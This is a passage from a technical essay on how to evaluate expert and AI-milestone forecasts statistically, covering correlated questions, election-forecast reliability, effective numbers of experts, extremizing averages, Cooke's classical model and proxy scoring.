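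*Repeated forecasts on one question* are the extreme case. A panel that updates its forecast every month for a year has twelve scores but only one outcome. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, object to the usual averaging of a forecaster's daily Brier scores because it can reward a flawed model for swings that predictably reverse, as long as they are in the direction of the eventual result. Suppose the true chance of an event stays at 60%. One forecaster always says 60%, and another jumps to 80% on half the days and returns to 60% on the others. If the event happens, the jumpy forecaster gets a better average score, 0.10 against 0.16. The worse forecaster therefore has a 60% chance of winning, and scoring them hourly instead of daily wouldn't change that.

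### The dispute over election forecasts

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) are pessimistic about judging forecasters from short records. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, they calculate how many elections it would take to tell whether the forecasters are any good. These elections happen every four years, and each produces dozens of closely related state results.

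They begin by comparing a forecaster who has a fixed probability of picking each election's winner with a pundit who tosses a coin. They assume that elections are independent and ask when the forecaster will have a 95% chance of having picked more winners than the pundit.

| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
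| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had picked three winners out of four, which corresponds to the 96-year row. Scoring probabilities instead of picks helps distinguish a forecaster from a weak rival. If the favorite always has an 89% chance, someone who says 89% will reliably outscore someone who says 50% after 28 years, but reliably outscoring someone who says 85% takes 2,588 years.

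The obvious reply is that each election also has about fifty state results. Grimmer and colleagues derive the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy over T elections with N states each, where σ² is the variance of a single result and ρ is the correlation between a forecaster's errors in different states:

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T.

Adding states shrinks only the first term, because the second depends only on the number of elections. This is the effective-number formula applied to each election. With ρ at 0.3, an election's 51 results would count as about 3 independent ones.

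They then simulated elections by treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and drawing the results for all states together, so that they were realistically correlated. The table shows how many years of elections it took to distinguish the true model from each of four other models at the 95% level.

| Rival forecast | Using Brier scores for states | Using errors in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
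| The Cycle | 68 | 2,612 |
| The Economist | 84 | more than 4,000 |
| PredictIt, a prediction market | 88 | 176 |
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 56 | 156 |

State results shorten the wait, but it is still longer than most forecasting careers. The simulation assumes that the same conditions recur every four years, which makes the rivals easier to tell apart than they are in reality.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who works on The Economist's forecast, agrees with much of this but thinks the comparison with a coin flip is unfair. He points out in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (Gelman, 2024) that forecasters predict vote margins as well as winners. Nobody would have called the 1984 landslide a coin flip, and a forecast that got its margin roughly right deserves more credit than one correct pick. Grimmer and colleagues replied that it would take 48 years to distinguish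 even a forecaster who is right 85% of the time from the pundit, and longer if the pundit could recognise an obvious landslide. But that calculation counts only wins and losses, which is what Gelman objects to.

Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight added that a coin-flipper doesn't know that Wyoming votes Republican and Connecticut votes Democratic. He suggested using how each state voted last time as a harder baseline. The economist Rajiv Sethi expected a coin-flipper to lose large sums on a prediction market. Sethi, Seager and Cai (2024) had turned this idea into a test. An imaginary trader believes a model's forecasts and trades on them at market prices, and the trader's profit or loss measures the model's accuracy. When Sethi and colleagues applied the test to the 2024 elections, no model beat the market on the presidency, but some beat it convincingly on less visible races.

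Gelman seems to be right about the coin flip, since margins contain much more information than wins and beating a coin flip over all fifty states is easy. But a national polling error still shifts nearly every state's margin in the same direction, so the margins share a cause. The two sides agree about comparing one serious forecast with another, which matters more to readers. Gelman wrote in *Nature* that a poor record can rule out extreme forecasts, such as the 99% chance that some gave Hillary Clinton in 2016, but that separating reasonable ones could take hundreds of years (*Why forecast an election that’s too close to call?*). AI panels have an advantage here, because their organisers can write new questions whenever they like.

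### What an evaluator can do

The simplest remedy is to group the questions by cause, average the panel's leads within each group, and treat each average as one observation, so the five thresholds count only once. This shrinks the sample and forces the evaluator to decide where one group ends and the next begins, which MacKinnon and colleagues say is often controversial. The evaluator should write down the groups before any questions resolve. The method also assumes that the groups are independent, but even sensible groups will move together if the whole field advances unusually quickly one year.

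*Grouped resampling* is a version of the bootstrap that draws whole groups of questions at random and recalculates the average lead each time. It allows for any pattern of dependence within a group, so nobody has to guess ρ. But it still needs many groups that are independent of each other.

An analyst can report the result under several values of ρ, as in the table for the specialists, in a few minutes and without dividing the questions into groups. But readers then get a range of answers and have to decide which ρ they believe. They can't work this out from one year's results, because the shared cause has occurred only once. Estimating how much success rates vary from year to year requires several years of results.

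An organiser can get more evidence only by asking better questions. They can ask about outcomes with different causes, such as a test score, a court ruling and the price of a chip, or ask which of two milestones will come first, so that the overall pace of progress matters less. Asking for a benchmark score itself, instead of whether it will pass each of five thresholds, gives more information about the result and makes it obvious that the question covers a single outcome.

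Early resolution dates allow several rounds of forecasting, each starting after the last has finished. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing AI forecasters over separate periods and stress that the forecasts themselves must be made on different dates. If a panel makes all its forecasts in January, an unexpected breakthrough in February can affect the answers in every later quarter. Paleka and colleagues also acknowledge that an event as large as the COVID-19 pandemic would affect almost any set of questions. But skill at forecasting the next three months may not carry over to the next ten years, so a reader who cares about the distant question may learn little from a good record on the near ones.

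### Three or four groups

Suppose the specialists' twenty questions fall into three groups. The usual standard error is calculated from the spread of the group averages, and three averages give a very poor estimate of spread. Sometimes they lie close together by chance, which makes the standard error much too small and a chance lead look significant. If the averages are normally distributed and the panel is truly no better or worse, a reader who uses the ordinary threshold of 1.96 standard errors will find a significant difference 19% of the time instead of 5%. With four groups, the figure is 14%. The correct thresholds are 4.30 standard errors for three groups and 3.18 for four, so only a very large and consistent lead would pass.

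Grouped resampling fails in a similar way. Drawing three groups with repeats has 27 equally likely outcomes, and one of them, with a probability of 3.7%, is the worst group three times. That is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval runs from the worst group's average to the best group's. It excludes zero whenever all three averages have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time if leads and deficits are equally likely.

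Switching the signs of the group averages at random avoids these false alarms, but with only three or four groups it can't detect a real lead at the 0.05 level. Three groups have eight possible patterns of signs, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.125. With four groups it is 0.0625. Five groups can give a p-value below 0.05, but only if the panel leads in all five.

Having many groups isn't always enough. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) finds that the most common test for a treatment effect gives far too many false positives when only a few groups, or all but a few, received the treatment. Similarly, if a panel departs from the baseline in only three groups out of twenty, those three provide all the evidence about whether the panel or the baseline is better. The paper also finds that *jackknife* methods, which repeat the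 calculation with each group left out in turn, are more reliable. With three or four groups, an evaluator can do this by hand and publish the panel's lead in each group and its overall lead with each group omitted. If the overall lead disappears without the group that contains the December model release, readers will know that it depended on one event.

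## When the experts think alike

The eight specialists can share mistakes. Suppose they have all read the same paper, which reports that a new model solved 80% of the problems in a difficult test. The problems had leaked into the model's training data, so its score was inflated, and all eight forecasts about the test are too high. Experts with the same training also tend to use the same methods, such as extending the same trend line. Colleagues at one company may know the same unpublished results and have the same reasons for optimism. People who discuss a question often end up with similar forecasts.

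Forecasters who read the same material can still reach different forecasts. Satopää and colleagues describe two people who follow the same campaign speech, one focusing on what the candidate says and the other on how the audience reacts. Each will make some errors that the other doesn't, and averaging their forecasts can reduce those errors.

### The effective number of experts

Suppose that each expert's error has a variance of σ² and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. We can treat each error as the sum of a part that all the experts share, with a variance of ρσ², and a part of the expert's own, with a variance of (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging k experts leaves the shared part untouched and divides the variance of the other part by k:

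variance of the average's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k.

Setting this equal to σ²/m, the variance for m independent experts, gives the same formula as for questions:

effective number of experts = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between experts' errors on one question (ρ) is 0.6, eight experts are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, or 8/(1 + 7 × 0.6). Adding more experts can't raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 1.7.

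| Experts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 80 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| no limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If each specialist is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of eight independent specialists would be off by 3.5 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average would be off by 8.1 points, and even an unlimited number of specialists would only reduce that to 7.7. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found that when errors follow a joint normal distribution, the upper limits on precision tend to be very low and the value of each additional source can fall rapidly.

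Where new experts come from matters much more than how many there are. Adding eight more specialists of the same kind raises the effective number only from 1.54 to 1.60. Replacing four of the original eight with people from another field would raise it to 2.9, if the newcomers' errors have a correlation of 0.6 with each other but none with those of the remaining four.

Estimating ρ from yes/no questions is difficult because the relevant error is the gap between a forecast and the true probability, which nobody observes. An evaluator who uses the gap between forecast and outcome instead will greatly overestimate ρ. If two experts make independent errors of about 10 points on events with a 70% chance, the gaps between their forecasts and the outcomes have a correlation of 0.95, because both gaps include the same random variation in the outcomes.

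### Agreement as evidence

Eight experts who agree may have reached their conclusions independently, or they may all be relying on one piece of evidence. Satopää and colleagues illustrate the difference with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody picks a coin at random and tosses it, and it comes up heads. The chance that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3, because that coin always lands heads and the fair one does so half the time. Two experts who both saw this toss will say 2/3, which is correct. If each expert instead saw a different toss of the same coin come up heads, each will still say 2/3, but the two tosses together make the probability 4/5.

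Whether experts share the same evidence matters more as the number of experts grows. Suppose a reader and all eight specialists began at 50%, and each specialist then found evidence that justified moving to 70%. If they all found the same evidence, the reader should also move to 70%. If each found separate evidence, and these pieces of evidence are independent given whether the event happens, the reader should multiply the eight odds of 7 to 3 together, which gives a probability of 99.9%.

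Experts can even agree on a forecast that their combined evidence rules out, like the two calibrated experts who both gave rain a 1/3 chance when it never rained. In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) compare rules for combining two experts' forecasts against an ideal forecaster who has all the evidence and knows how it is related. They prove that if the evidence can be related in any way, the worst-case gap in expected Brier score is at least 0.25 for every rule. Always answering 50% achieves exactly 0.25, so in the worst case no rule improves on ignoring the experts. If the experts' evidence is independent given the underlying state of the world, like separate tosses of the same coin, a rule that combines their log-odds comes within 0.0255 of the ideal forecaster. Readers therefore have to know or assume something about where the forecasts came from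 to make good use of agreement, and organisers can help by asking each expert to list their main sources.

### Moving an average away from 50%

When experts have different evidence, the average of their forecasts is usually too close to 50%. Each expert forecasts cautiously to allow for what they don't know, including what the other experts know, and averaging the forecasts keeps that caution. The standard correction is to *extremize* the average, which means moving it towards 0% or 100%, whichever is closer.

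Satopää and colleagues' *partial-information model* shows how far to move it. The model treats all the evidence about an event as a pool of small pieces, some positive and some negative, and the event happens if their sum is above zero. Each expert sees a share δ of the pool, and a proportion λ of what one expert sees is also visible to any other. If the evidence an expert sees adds up to X, the expert's forecast is

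p = Φ(X/√(1 − δ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The term 1 − δ is the variance of the evidence that the expert can't see.

To combine the forecasts, the analyst converts each one to its *probit*, the value of z for which Φ(z) equals the forecast, and takes the average. The analyst then multiplies that average by

m√(1 − δ)/√(1 − mδ), where m = k/(1 + (k − 1)λ),

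and uses Φ to convert the result back to a probability. Here m is the effective number of experts, with the overlap λ in place of the correlation. Multiplying by m adds up the evidence that the experts don't share, and the denominator shrinks because less of the pool remains unseen.

Suppose each of the eight specialists sees a tenth of the evidence, and the average of their probits corresponds to 70%.

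| Overlap between experts' evidence | Effective number of experts | Best combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 70% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 72% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 80% |
| 30% | 2.6 | 93% |
| 0% | 8 | over 99.9% |

The model assumes that everyone started from 50%. When experts start from another probability, the correction should move the average away from that starting point. For example, if two experts both began at 90% and separate evidence led each to lower their forecast to 70%, the combined forecast should be about 38%. Extremizing away from 50% would wrongly raise it above 70%.

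Satopää and colleagues tested the model on 44 superforecasters' predictions of 123 international events, 23 of which happened. Each event had 17 to 34 forecasts. The researchers estimated δ and λ from those forecasts alone, reasoning that well-informed forecasts tend to be further from 50% and that forecasts based on the same evidence tend to be similar. The simple mean had a Brier score of 0.132, the average of the probits 0.128 and the model 0.123. Always forecasting the share of events that happened would have scored 0.152. The model's lead of 0.009 over the mean is encouraging but could easily be luck. If the two sets of forecasts typically differed by 10 points, MacKay's limit on the standard deviation of the lead would also be 0.009.

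Inferring overlap from similarity can also be a mistake. The model leaves identical forecasts unchanged, because separate evidence rarely leads several people to exactly the same number. But eight people who each saw a different toss of the coin come up heads would all say exactly 2/3.

### When the correction does harm

Extremizing makes a forecast worse if the experts have already shared their evidence. Suppose the specialists' average forecast of 70% is exactly right because they all know the same things, but an analyst assumes an overlap of only 30% and publishes 93%. The expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.26, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The opposite mistake, publishing 70% when 93% is right, adds the same amount to the expected Brier score. But wrongly extremizing worsens the expected log score by 0.24, while wrongly leaving the forecast alone worsens it by 0.16,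 so an analyst who can't tell how much the evidence overlaps has some reason to leave the average alone.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) shows this problem in real forecasts. The researchers used data from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people for forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They formed groups of ten forecasters and varied how many were teammates. One of their methods tries to separate random disagreement from private evidence, which usually leads it to extremize the average. It did worse than a plain average of probits when almost all ten forecasters were teammates. Teammates could discuss their evidence, so their remaining disagreements were mostly random, but the method always treats part of any disagreement as private evidence.

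The partial-information model predicts the same thing. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, who developed it, report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, because its members are well informed and work together. A panel of AI specialists who read the same papers and meet for a workshop before forecasting is probably more like such a team than a group of strangers. Twenty resolved questions are too few to settle this, since it could take around 620 to show that 80% is a better forecast than 70%, even if 80% is exactly right.

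### Bias, information and noise

Whether averaging helps depends on the kind of error the experts make. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) divide forecast error into three parts in *Bias, Information, Noise*. Bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. The third part comes from missing information.

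They explain the difference between information, noise and bias with two tosses of a fair coin, where the event is that both land heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25%, for an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Someone who has seen the first toss says 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails, for an expected score of 0.125. A third person sees an unrelated toss but thinks it is one of the two, and so also says 50% half the time and 0% the other half. This person's forecasts vary as much as the second person's, but the variation is noise, and the expected score is 0.25. Someone who wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased, and says 36% before seeing any toss.

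To measure these parts in real forecasts, the study uses a model in which an event happens when an unseen normal variable Z* is above zero, and each forecaster relies on an imperfect version of it, Z. Bias is the difference between the means of Z and Z*. Information is their covariance, which ranges from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. Noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance.

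Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to Good Judgment Project forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. They defined "yes" on every question as a change from the status quo, so a positive bias means expecting too much change. The table compares untrained people working alone with superforecasters on the same 140 questions.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
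| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Average Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The study also estimates how much each group's Brier score would fall if its forecasts became perfect. The effect of removing one kind of error depends on which others remain, so the estimates average over all six possible orders of removal. Across the comparison groups, eliminating noise would reduce the score by 49–56%, eliminating bias by 17–35%, and supplying the missing information by 15–27%. Noise therefore contributed roughly twice as much as either of the others. These results are for individual forecasts about geopolitics a month ahead, and AI specialists forecasting several years ahead may have a different mixture of errors. The noise estimate may also include systematic errors that the model doesn't describe, although Satopää and colleagues' checks on simulated and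 experimental data make it unlikely that this explains the whole result.

Averaging reduces noise that differs between experts, but not a bias they share. Suppose the true chance of each milestone is 50%, and the specialists' forecasts are 20 points too high with independent noise of 10 points. Averaging eight of them cuts the noise to 3.5 points but leaves the 20-point bias unchanged, so the expected Brier loss falls only from 0.050 to 0.041. A reader who sees only the forecasts would think the specialists agree closely on about 70%.

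A simple mean can also add bias. In the comparison of aggregators, averaging untrained individuals' probabilities reduced noise, which improved their expected Brier score by about 0.07, but it also increased bias and reduced information, which worsened the score by about 0.02. The bias arises because a forecast near 0% can err much further upwards than downwards, which pulls the mean towards 50%. Averaging the probits, which have no upper or lower limit, avoided nearly all of this.

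Discussion may improve a panel's forecasts even though it makes the members' errors more alike. Among trained forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, those in teams had more information and less bias and noise than those working alone, and their average Brier score was 0.14 instead of 0.19 on the same 191 questions. For example, discussion might reduce each specialist's typical error from 10 points to 7 but raise the correlation between their errors from 0.6 to 0.9. The effective number of experts would fall from 1.5 to 1.1, but the typical error of the average forecast would improve from 8.1 points to 6.7. The effective number measures how much averaging adds to a single member's forecast, so a panel shouldn't maximise it for its own sake.

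### Eight experts on twenty questions

Eight experts who each answer twenty questions produce 160 scores, and an analyst can easily make the mistake of treating them as independent observations in a standard test. If every expert gives each of twenty milestones a 70% chance of arriving on time, and 14 do, the data contain 112 successes in 160 forecasts, but seven of the experts have only repeated the first one's forecasts. Treating the scores as independent gives a p-value against a coin flip of less than one in a million and a likelihood ratio in the experts' favor of more than 500,000. Counting each question once gives the correct values, 0.058 and 5.2.

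Experts who disagree usually provide only a little more evidence about how well a typical member forecasts. If any two experts' leads over the baseline on the same question have a correlation of 0.9, the 160 scores count as about 22 independent ones. The simplest remedy is to score the panel's aggregate forecast, which gives one score per question, and then allow for any dependence between questions.

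An analyst can bootstrap the panel's score by drawing either the experts or the twenty questions at random, with repeats, while keeping the other fixed. Resampling the experts shows whether another panel of similar people would have scored about the same, while resampling the questions shows whether this panel would do well again on similar questions.

Resampling experts and resampling questions can give very different ranges. Suppose four specialists always say 60% and the other four always say 80%, so their mean is 70%. With 14 successes in 20, the mean leads the coin flip by 0.04. If the analyst resamples experts, more than 99% of the new panels have a lead between 0.034 and 0.040. If the analyst resamples questions instead, the 95% range runs from −0.04 to 0.12. Reporting only the first range would make the panel's skill look almost certain, but that range shows only that the result doesn't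 depend much on which of these eight people took part.

Resampling the experts can't reveal a mistake they all share, because every resampled panel is drawn from the same people. A claim that specialists of this kind would generally beat the baseline covers new experts and new questions, so the analyst should resample both.

### How many experts are enough

The benefit of adding people to a panel falls off quickly. Satopää and colleagues compared aggregators using 250 random groups at each of several sizes from 5 to 75 people. For people without training, larger groups improved the averages only slightly, mostly by reducing noise, and the mean stayed too close to 50%. The method that allows for private evidence improved more with extra people, but even with five it did as well as the best simple average.

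This is what we would expect from the formula. If individual forecasters are typically off by 10 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, increasing the group from 5 to 75 people reduces the typical error of their average forecast only from 6.6 points to 5.6.

A few good forecasters can therefore match a very large crowd. If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.6 in both groups, five experts will be as accurate as an unlimited crowd when their individual errors are 6% smaller than those of the crowd's members. Group size matters more when errors are less correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, the five experts' errors would have to be 40% smaller.

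Mannes, Soll and Larrick tested this idea in *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014). They ranked people by a sign of ability, such as recent accuracy, and averaged the opinions of the best few. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, averaging the top five was accurate in a wide range of settings, whereas relying on the whole crowd or a single expert worked well in some settings and badly in others. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* used forecasts of almost 200 current events by 1,233 people. It measured each person's performance relative to the group and took a weighted average of the forecasts from those who made a positive contribution. This did better than weighting everyone equally.

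These results support small panels only when the organiser can tell who forecasts well. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, note that a whole crowd is hard to beat in areas with a lot of luck, such as picking stocks, but that smaller groups may do better where some people are demonstrably more skilled. Seniority and reputation may be poor guides to forecasting skill, and twenty resolved questions are too few to rank eight specialists reliably. Averaging the forecasts of the top five is safer than relying on the apparent winner, because the luck in their records partly cancels out. An organiser without long track records still needs another way to choose or weight the specialists, such as testing them on questions whose answers the organiser already knows.

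## Checks that do not wait for the forecasts to resolve

The *classical model* is the best-developed way of testing specialists on *seed questions*, whose answers the organiser knows but the specialists don't. The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues first proposed it in 1988, and analysts have used it with panels on volcanoes, nuclear safety and melting ice sheets. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, in which panels had between 4 and 21 experts and between 7 and 17 seed questions, most often ten.

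### One specialist, ten questions

The answer to each seed question is a quantity, such as an AI model's score on an unpublished test. The specialist estimates three values, or *quantiles*, that the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the specialist is calibrated, the true answer falls in them with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

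Suppose specialist A answers ten seed questions. Two answers are below A's 5% value, four are between the 5% and 50% values, three are between the 50% and 95% values, and one is above the 95% value. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the mismatch between these shares and the expected ones with the *relative information*, the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals, where s is the observed share and p the expected one:

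0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.178.

Multiplying by twice the number of questions gives 3.56. If A's quantiles are right and the questions are independent, this statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of intervals), which exceeds 3.56 about 31% of the time. This p-value, 0.31, is A's *statistical accuracy*. A score near zero means that a calibrated expert would rarely do so badly. The approximation is rough for ten questions, and an exact calculation gives 0.36. Nobody can score above 0.83 on ten questions, because a perfect match would need half an answer in each outer interval.

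The *information score* measures how narrow the specialist's ranges are. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every specialist's quantiles and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. Suppose this gives a range of test scores from 15 to 75, and A's three values are 30, 40 and 55. A's four intervals then cover 25%, 16.7%, 25% and 33.3% of the range. The score is the relative information again, this time comparing A's probabilities with those widths:

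0.05 ln(0.05/0.25) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.167) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.333) = 0.54.

The analyst averages this over the ten questions to get each specialist's information score. The true answers barely affect that score, so specialists can raise it just by giving narrower ranges.

A specialist's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The table compares A with two colleagues, assuming for simplicity that each gives equally informative ranges on all ten questions.

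| Specialist | 5%, 50% and 95% values | Answers in the four intervals | Statistical accuracy | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 40, 55 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 40% |
| B | 35, 40, 47.5 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.014 | 1.13 | 4% |
| C | 26, 40, 60 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 56% |

B's ranges are half as wide as A's, which doubles the information score. But five of the ten answers fall outside B's ranges, compared with three for A, so B's statistical accuracy is 1/22 of A's. Cooke wants accuracy to dominate so that information matters mainly when comparing experts who are about equally well calibrated.

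The model also gives no weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the aggregate the best combined score on the seed questions. The aggregate is a weighted average of the specialists' probability distributions, and often only one or two of them get any weight.

### What a seed score can miss

Ten seed questions are too few to catch moderate overconfidence. Suppose a specialist's 90% ranges contain the answer only 70% of the time, with the misses split evenly above and below the range. This person's statistical accuracy has only about a 30% chance of falling below 0.05. Many experts do far worse, however. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 studies and found that 75% were below 0.05.

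Some of those experts may have been unlucky rather than overconfident, because seed questions often share a cause. If all ten questions are about AI test scores from one unusually fast year, most of the answers may land in everybody's upper intervals. Calleo simulated calibrated experts and found that 2.9% scored below 0.05 on ten independent seed questions, compared with 14.3% under the strongest dependence tested. With a hundred questions, the shares were 6.1% and 68.4%, so adding more strongly dependent questions made false alarms much more common. In three real studies on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

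Correcting for the dependence makes the p-values more accurate, but in Calleo's simulations, aggregates using the corrected weights did about as well on new questions as those using the ordinary weights, or slightly worse. The weighting only needs to rank the worst experts lowest, and the ordinary weights still do this even though they penalise every expert too harshly.

A more basic objection is that statistical accuracy rewards calibration but not discrimination. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, defends this choice with two imaginary forecasters who each give 1,000 forecasts of rain, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it never rains after a forecast of 45% or less and always rains after a forecast of 55% or more. The second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.083 against 0.168, and Cooke regards this as a defect of scoring each question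 separately. But only the second forecaster separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, so the Brier score seems to rank the two correctly if the aim is to find out who knows something.

### Does weighting beat a plain average?

The weights and the cut-off come from the seed questions, so the weighted aggregate is bound to look good on them. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, its combined score was typically 3.4 times that of an equally weighted average. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method does on questions that were not used to set the weights.

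Colson and Cooke report that Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the experts' weights using the others, and tested the weighted forecast on the removed question. These performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, there would be a 21% chance of performance weights doing better in at least 9.

Cooke objects that this procedure is biased against weighting, because removing a question helps whoever answered it badly. Colson and Cooke give the example of two experts, one who says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and one who says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails they have equal weight, and their average is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert fits the remaining tosses four times as well as the second and gets four times the weight. The aggregate then gives heads 68% and the missing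 tail only 32%. Likewise, if the analyst leaves out a head, the aggregate gives that head only 32%. The bias is real, but it arises because one toss can change the weights so much, which is a weakness in a method that people usually apply to ten questions. Cooke reports that removing one seed question out of ten often changes the aggregate's statistical accuracy by a factor of two or three.

Cooke instead took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each, split each study's questions in half, and used each half to set the experts' weights for the other. Weighting won 20 of the 26 tests. The probability of 20 or more wins by luck is 0.0047, not the 0.0012 Cooke reports, which is the probability of 21 or more. This calculation assumes that the two tests in each study are independent, although the same experts took part in both.

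In 2014, Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every way of splitting the seed questions in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke ran a corrected version of the 2014 code on the 33 newer studies. They proposed judging the method by the splits that use 80% of the questions to set the weights, since smaller sets make the weights too unstable.

| Analysis | How it split the seed questions | Wins for weighting | Typical combined score, relative to equal weights |
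|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | one left out at a time | 9 of 14 studies | not reported |
| Cooke | two halves | 20 of 26 tests | not reported |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | every possible split | 45 of 62 studies | 2.25 |
| Colson and Cooke | every possible split | 23 of 33 studies | 1.32 |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% to set weights, 20% to test | 26 of 33 studies | 1.44 |

Eggstaff and colleagues had divided some of the large studies among the 62 into parts with the same experts. Colson and Cooke removed those, along with studies that were also in their own set. Weighting had performed better in 31 of the remaining 40.

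Weighting therefore seems to beat equal weights on this measure, but by much less on new questions than on the original seed questions. On new questions, the weighted aggregate had lower statistical accuracy than the plain average, at 75% of the plain average's value in the 80% splits. Its combined score was still higher because its information score was twice as high. This trade-off may suit a reader who wants narrower ranges, but may not suit one who is mainly worried about overconfidence.

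The evidence on single best guesses is mixed. Eggstaff and colleagues found that the weighted aggregate's median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million test predictions, which reuse the same seed questions many times. Cooke mentions an earlier experiment that found no significant difference.

Weighting helps most when the panel has at least one statistically accurate expert. In Colson and Cooke's 80% splits, the typical gain was 54% when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.05, and 14% when it wasn't. The number of experts and the number of seed questions made no detectable difference.

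### From seed questions to unprecedented events

All of these tests use some seed questions to predict performance on other seed questions. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that analysts can rarely check the forecasts the panel was assembled to make, because organisers turn to experts when they have no other way to find out.

Seed scores may carry over to long-run forecasts, because a specialist whose 90% ranges keep missing last year's test scores probably underestimates uncertainty elsewhere too. It seems sensible to widen or ignore that person's ranges, even for an event that has never happened. But knowledge of recent facts also helps on seed questions, and it may not help anyone judge whether an AI system will run a company by 2035. Two specialists could do equally well on the seed questions and have completely different theories about the long run.

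An organiser can make seed questions a better test by choosing ones that resemble the real questions. Asking for a figure that a laboratory will publish next month tests forecasting better than asking for last year's figure, which mostly tests memory. If the real questions are about breakthroughs, seeds about sudden changes are a better test than seeds about steady trends. But no seed can cover an event unlike anything before it, so a good seed score is stronger evidence that the panel isn't carelessly overconfident than that it can foresee unprecedented events.

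### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

If nobody will know the outcome for decades, an organiser can score forecasts against other people's forecasts. In *reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, each forecaster predicts the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters who have the same task, and the organiser rewards those who come closest.

*Proxy scoring*, which Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2017, asks forecasters for their own probabilities but scores them against a stand-in for the outcome, such as an average of other people's forecasts. To see why this can work, let q be the forecast, p the true probability and y the proxy. The expected squared gap between forecast and proxy is

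(q − average value of y)² + variance of y.

If the proxy is right on average, the first term is (q − p)², so forecasters do best by reporting the true probability, as they do under the Brier score. The second term replaces the p(1 − p) that comes from chance outcomes, and it is usually much smaller. Suppose the true chance of each milestone is 70% and the proxy is typically off by 10 points in either direction. If the errors are independent, about 7 questions would be enough to show with 80% power that a forecast of 70% scores better than one of 50%, compared with 142 questions using real outcomes.

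That saving depends on the proxy being right on average. Suppose instead that the true chance is 50%, seven of the specialists forecast 20 points too high on average, with independent noise of 10 points, and the eighth correctly says 50%. If the organiser scores each specialist against the mean of the other seven, the correct one has an expected score of 0.041 and each of the others about 0.012. The panel passes the test easily, even though the only correct specialist ranks last. Scoring against real outcomes would reverse the ranking, with expected Brier scores of 0.25 for the correct specialist and 0.30 for the others.

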